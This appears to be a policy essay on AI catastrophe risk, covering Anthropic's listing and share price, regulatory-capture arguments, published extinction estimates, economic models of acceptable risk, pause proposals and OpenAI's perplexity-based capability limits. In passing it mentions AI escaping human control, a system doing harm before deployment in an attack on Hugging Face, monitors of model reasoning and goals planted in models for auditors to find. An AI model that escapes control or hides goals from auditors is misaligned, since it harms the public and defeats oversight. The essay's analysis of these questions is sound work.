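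Still, danger is part of the sales pitch. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Mint, Anthropic's founders say they created the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". A company that can handle those dangers appears more valuable when they are greater.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of AI. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Journalists called the same document one of the wildest in history, but they were comparing it with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. If Anthropic talked about danger mainly to attract investors, it should have done so more in the prospectus.

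Mowshowitz's reading leads to a different and more serious complaint, that Anthropic could leave investors and voters with very different ideas of what it wants. He says that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals without this process. Five weeks after Anthropic published that plan, Amodei asked Congress to limit the same process. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind every company.

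Some of Anthropic's positions have also hurt its business. Nolan reports that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology because it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Refusing the Pentagon may have won Anthropic admirers and customers elsewhere, but the loss of government business makes advertising an unlikely motive.

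### The day the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay, and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise might suggest that investors reward companies for sounding worried.

The timing gives that idea some support. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened after the announcement and gained roughly another 8% by the close.

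Index funds are one likely reason. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its main global indexes at that day's close, and funds that copy those indexes have to buy the shares whatever their managers think of safety. Other investors knew this and could buy first. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday. According to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), JPMorgan thinks only a relatively small part of the stock can be traded freely, and large orders move the price of such a stock more.

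Anthropic's encryption result, which it disclosed the same day after a weekend of rumours, may also have contributed to the rise, since some investors may have taken it as proof of how capable the unreleased models are. The Nasdaq Composite also gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), but that would explain only about a tenth of the rise in Anthropic's shares if they simply moved with the index. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, so the delay was not entirely news.

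One day's price isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Economists usually compare a share's movement after an announcement with its movement on an ordinary day, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only seven days, which provided no ordinary days for comparison. They opened at $111.50 on November 19, touched $73.85 six days later and reached $123.20 on December 3. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that investors are still working out how to value the company.

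Even if the delay had caused the whole rise, investors might have welcomed it for a sensible reason, such as a lower chance of lawsuits or a ban. Their reaction would show what they believed about Anthropic's profits, but not why Amodei ordered the delay, let alone whether the next model was dangerous.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

Sacks calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues in Ya Libnan's article that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. If compliance had cost $20 million over those six months, Anthropic would have spent about 0.12% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $40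 million in revenue would have spent half.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this by applying the rules only to the most capable models. But exempting small models would leave some risks uncovered, especially from those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Unlike a fixed cost, the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one would slow the leaders most. However, a delay that applies to every company can still help the leaders by making it harder for others to overtake them.

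Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, suspects that the largest companies are using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. In the same Los Angeles Times article, Conrad Stosz, who formerly led the US government's AI testing centre, observes that the companies wanted to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than have more oversight from that centre. Stosz's criticism was fair in September, but by the end of November Amodei was asking for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and for government power to block training or releases. Those measures would leave Anthropic with much less control over who examined it.

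The companies' lobbying doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture. *Time* published documents in 2023 showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all start-ups. Anthropic first asked for the bill to be weakened, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company trying to crush start-ups had little to gain from the bill, but OpenAI's opposition suggests that it liked regulation in general more than this bill. In federal disclosures for the same year, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, compared with more than $24 million for Meta, though these totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for.

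Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, also distrusts the companies, but he fears that their warnings will take the place of rules rather than produce them, as Sacks fears. He told the Associated Press that their talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for real action. So far Kokotajlo has the better evidence, because eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the United States had a voluntary accord and no new law.

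### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The idea that machines might escape human control is much older than the AI companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers hadn't wanted. Legg and Altman both published their fears before they had an AI company to promote. These warnings don't prove that the fear is correct, and Turing knew nothing about language models, but they do show that the companies didn't invent the idea to attract investors.

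People who left the companies know more about current systems. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the listing, and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his shares vested. There is less reason to suspect a financial motive in their testimony than in Amodei's, but people who leave because they are frightened aren't a representative sample of those who have seen the models.

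The safety claim has less independent support. Narayanan and Kapoor have no AI company to promote and think that society can manage the harm, but they don't claim that anyone can control a superintelligence.

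## How much risk is acceptable and who may accept it

Several people who build AI have estimated the chance that it will end in catastrophe. Their estimates are far above the risks that regulators accept from a nuclear plant or an aircraft, but the estimates cover different events and periods.

### The estimates

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei**, October 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None |
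| **Musk**, March 2024 | "about 10% or 20%" | AI ends humanity | None |
| **Amodei**, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| **Hubinger**, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| **AI researchers**, autumn 2023 | Median of 5% | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None |
| **AI researchers**, autumn 2023 | Median of 10% | The same outcome, because people can't control AI | None |

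Amodei gave his estimates on *The Logan Bartlett Show* and at an Axios event in Washington, and Musk gave his at a technology conference. Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate Business Today also puts at 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his estimate on X. The researchers gave theirs in AI Impacts' survey.

Amodei's estimates include disasters that people could survive, such as a war or a permanent dictatorship. Hubinger's covers only the death of everyone. He added that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

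AI Impacts put its two questions to different groups of researchers. The median estimate was 5% for extinction caused by AI and 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the difference between the medians means very little.

Amodei's 25% could be consistent with his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small", because he may expect people to make many wrong choices. For example, if the risk were 2% with the right choices and 40% without them, an overall estimate of 25% would mean that he gave the right choices only about a 40% chance.

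### What such a number means

An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year because it has records of millions of them, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is therefore expressing a degree of belief. They are about as confident of a catastrophe as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of 10 red balls and 90 white ones.

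Some such beliefs can still be better than others. People can check whether the events a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, although a good record of predicting elections is only weak evidence that the forecaster can estimate the risk of extinction. They can also check whether the estimate of that risk is consistent with the forecaster's other beliefs.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is fairly easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it is very hard, with a 50% risk. Their overall estimate should be

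0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

Almost all of this risk comes from the case where alignment is hard. If research could show whether it is, developers could stop if alignment is hard and build at a 1% risk if it isn't. A large but uncertain risk is therefore a reason to find out more before going ahead.

### Limits for nuclear plants and aircraft

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. The table compares that annual rate with limits and goals set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

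| Event | Highest acceptable chance | A 1% yearly risk is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain:** an industrial activity kills a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 times |
| **Britain:** one industrial accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | 50 times |
| **United States:** a reactor's core suffers serious damage | 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor | 100 times |
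| **United States:** a particular kind of failure destroys an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | About 1,100 times, if the aircraft never landed |

Regulators set the aircraft figure by assuming an airliner might have a hundred such kinds of failure. Even if it had all hundred, the 1% risk would be about 11 times higher than their combined risk.

Engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown partly from the failure records of valves and pumps, which are better evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. Their estimates can still be too optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, about one every 4,000 reactor-years.

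No regulator wrote these limits with extinction in mind. A 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people means 830 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide from all causes in 13 years. The British limit for large accidents allows about one expected death per century from an accident that kills 50. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to extinction would allow only a one in 830 billion chance of it each year.

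People accept bigger risks for bigger benefits, and the benefits of AGI could be far larger than those of a power station. But it is unclear whether they could justify a risk of this size.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. The society should carry on as long as

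δ × *v* ≤ *g*.

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so the society should carry on. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and it should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks.

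As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from consuming more. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Every doubling of consumption is equally valuable when γ is 1, but worth half as much as the previous doubling when γ is 2. With a 1% yearly risk, the society should stop once *v* reaches 10.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption grows | Total risk of extinction |
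|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

A one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking in the first row but far too high in the other two, although people in all three rows face the same technology.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

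| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption justifies so little risk because the value it adds to life is limited. When γ is 2, Jones's formula gives a year of life a value of 6 today and never more than 7, however rich people become. A person who expected no other growth should therefore accept a risk of at most one seventh, or about 14%, to reach the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to about 7%.

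Longer lives raise the limit so much because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. For anyone whose γ is 2 or more, Amodei's hope that AI will cure diseases is a much better argument for taking risks than his hope of rapid growth. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is too high to accept for growth alone, but could be low enough if people also lived twice as long.

Jones doesn't claim to have settled whether to stop AI. He finds the results with γ at 1 unappealing, and his models leave out the possibility that safety research will lower the risk while society waits. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma*, as corrected in 2025, adds pauses to Jones's model and finds that some are worthwhile.

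### The deaths that delay would cause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the fear of superintelligence with a 2014 book. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, now argues that people will also die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

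In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. He reaches that figure by assuming that the choice is between launching now and never launching, that the medical benefits arrive at once, and that only people alive today count. He also assumes that a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one, though he notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

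The answer changes when waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom's model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. If launching today carries a 20% risk, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls below about 18%:

39/40 × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.80.

This exaggerates the harm of a short delay, because only about one person in 130 now dies each year. At that rate, the risk would have to fall only from 20% to about 19.4% to justify a one-year delay. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, Bostrom's argument supports taking that time.

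Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favors reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers will learn fastest once they can study the actual system. But a system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a late one. But people don't always agree with a model of their interests. The mathematician Olle Häggström, for example, is 58 and calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

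### Future generations and irreversibility

If future people count as much as those alive today, the harm from delay is small compared with the harm from extinction. If humanity could otherwise survive for ten million years, a year's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that future, so it would be worth waiting a year to lower the risk of extinction by even one in ten million. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, and he says his new paper deliberately leaves future generations out. People who think nobody is worse off for never being born can reject this objection. Bostrom's defenders can also say that governments rarely plan for people who might live thousands of years from now.

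Jones finds that caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 3, caring more lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer. That result depends on the choice being between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If a society could get the same medicine 50 years later at a much lower risk, the loss from waiting would be very small compared with the benefit to all later generations.

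Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a society that waits can still build superintelligence later. Supporters of an early launch answer that every death during the delay is irreversible too, and that a pause meant to be short could become permanent. Both points are correct, but they don't make the losses equal. Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he concedes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse. Anyone who does should accept less risk than his tables allow.

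### Who may accept the risk

Bostrom's patient decides only about her own operation, whereas a company that builds superintelligence decides for 8.3 billion people, many of whom would refuse. Getting everyone's consent is impossible, and stopping AI would also deny dying people a chance they might want to take. For other public dangers, an accountable government usually sets the limit and an independent body enforces it, and a company can't gain that authority just by being careful.

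Jacob Coxon made this objection when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Coxon, 27, had spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

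In the post, which Hindustan Times quotes at length, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is office chat software). He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

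Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ..." and are not clearly on track to have one. He stayed at the company, so two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

Within a week, Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman agreed with it. Neither man was necessarily responding to Coxon, since The New Indian Express quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Pacing addresses Coxon's complaint about speed but not the one about who decides. OpenAI came closer to addressing that in November, when it wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. David Sacks takes the opposite view, arguing that companies with dangerous unreleased models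 should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to intervene, according to Business Today.

Polls suggest that most Americans side with Coxon. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Neither result measures how much risk people would accept, and both polls covered only Americans, although an AI catastrophe could kill people in every country.

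### Build at speed, pace or prohibit

President Trump, Vice President J.D. Vance and Jensen Huang want AI companies to keep building quickly. Vance says the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". This policy makes sense if the risk is tiny, if waiting would not reduce it, or if a rival would otherwise build something more dangerous.

Delaying superintelligence makes sense if the risk is substantial and safety research can reduce it quickly. Suppose the risk is 10% today and halves with each year of waiting. If one person in 130 dies each year and superintelligence would save the rest, it is worth waiting three years, by which time the risk is 1.25%. During a fourth year, slightly more people would die than the further reduction in risk would be expected to save. This calculation uses Bostrom's standard, which ignores future generations, and counting them would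 justify a much longer wait.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of American adults said that developers should not create superhuman AI before proving it safe and controllable, or should never create it. The poll question included nothing about the possible downsides of a delay.

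The statement is the only one of these policies that requires public consent. But it sets no maximum risk and does not name a body to decide when scientists have reached a consensus. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, made more specific proposals in a September 2026 *Statement*. He wants countries to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, halt recursive self-improvement, bar from their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements, and hold executives criminally liable for significant harm. Criminal liability might prevent smaller disasters, but it could not be enforced after human extinction.

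Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, or to the military if governments exempted national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, causing AI to advance suddenly when the pause ended. If people paused too early and concluded it was pointless, they might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A badly designed pacing agreement could cause many of the same problems. These problems are reasons to make the rules verifiable and have them cover algorithms as well as finished models, but they don't show that every pause would do more harm than good.

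### The promises to stop

Amodei and OpenAI have each described circumstances in which they would not build superintelligence.

| | Amodei's promise | OpenAI's preference |
|---|---|---|
| **What it says** | Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely | OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control |
| **What would trigger it** | A change of mind at Anthropic | A conclusion that building it would mean losing control |
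| **Who would judge** | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **What would enforce it** | Nothing outside the company, unless Congress passes a law | Nothing outside the company, unless developers agree on binding standards |

Amodei's promise sets a very low bar for continuing, because he only has to believe that safety is possible, even if he thinks it unlikely. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This admission did not trigger the promise, and nothing in the promise's wording suggests that it should have.

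Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, which was a clearer trigger, but it dropped the pledge in February. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Anthropic as telling investors in its prospectus that the call for pacing by Amodei, its chief executive, "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so investors had no reason to think that Anthropic had bound itself to stop.

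OpenAI's wording is better in one respect, because it depends on whether OpenAI's own way of building superintelligence would keep people in control. It would therefore apply even if someone had shown that safe superintelligence was possible in principle. But a company may not discover that it has lost control until it is too late to stop, so the preference needs a test that works in advance. OpenAI calls the preference a commitment that every frontier company should be willing to make, but sets no penalty for breaking it. Its pause in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, is some evidence that it will act on a danger it has already seen.

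A promise that outsiders could rely on would name a measurable trigger and an independent judge. For example, a company could promise to stop training more capable models if outside auditors twice failed to find a goal that researchers had planted in a model.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has at least proposed a measurable limit. In its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November, Jakub Pachocki suggests that companies agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not exceed it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

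Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models as log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Companies can't test for an ability they haven't thought of, which is a good reason to set a limit before anyone reaches those scores.

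Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, and Pachocki admits several of them. It does not capture gains from later training or from letting a model reason for longer. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A company could obey a strict limit on perplexity and still make its models much more dangerous through reinforcement learning.

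The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and its log-perplexity is 0.80, or 0.20 per character. Another's tokens average five characters and its log-perplexity is 0.95, or 0.19 per character. The second model predicts text better but has the worse score. Microsoft published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models, but only because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had access to OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring error per byte of text instead, which would solve the problem of differing tokens but still require shared test data.

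The choice of test data matters too. Pachocki's scores measure how well the models predict OpenAI's own code. If regulators used the same test, a company could train its model on much less code and stay within the limit while the model became better at biology.

Some text is unpredictable, so a model's score can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the lowest score it could reach. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only about 17% if it were 0.30. Equal drops in the score may therefore bring very different gains in ability, which makes it hard to decide how far apart to set the limits.

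Other tests could cover some of these gaps. Even a flawed number that inspectors can check would be better than a promise that depends on a company's beliefs. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Pachocki thinks that AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027 and that safety research probably won't keep up.
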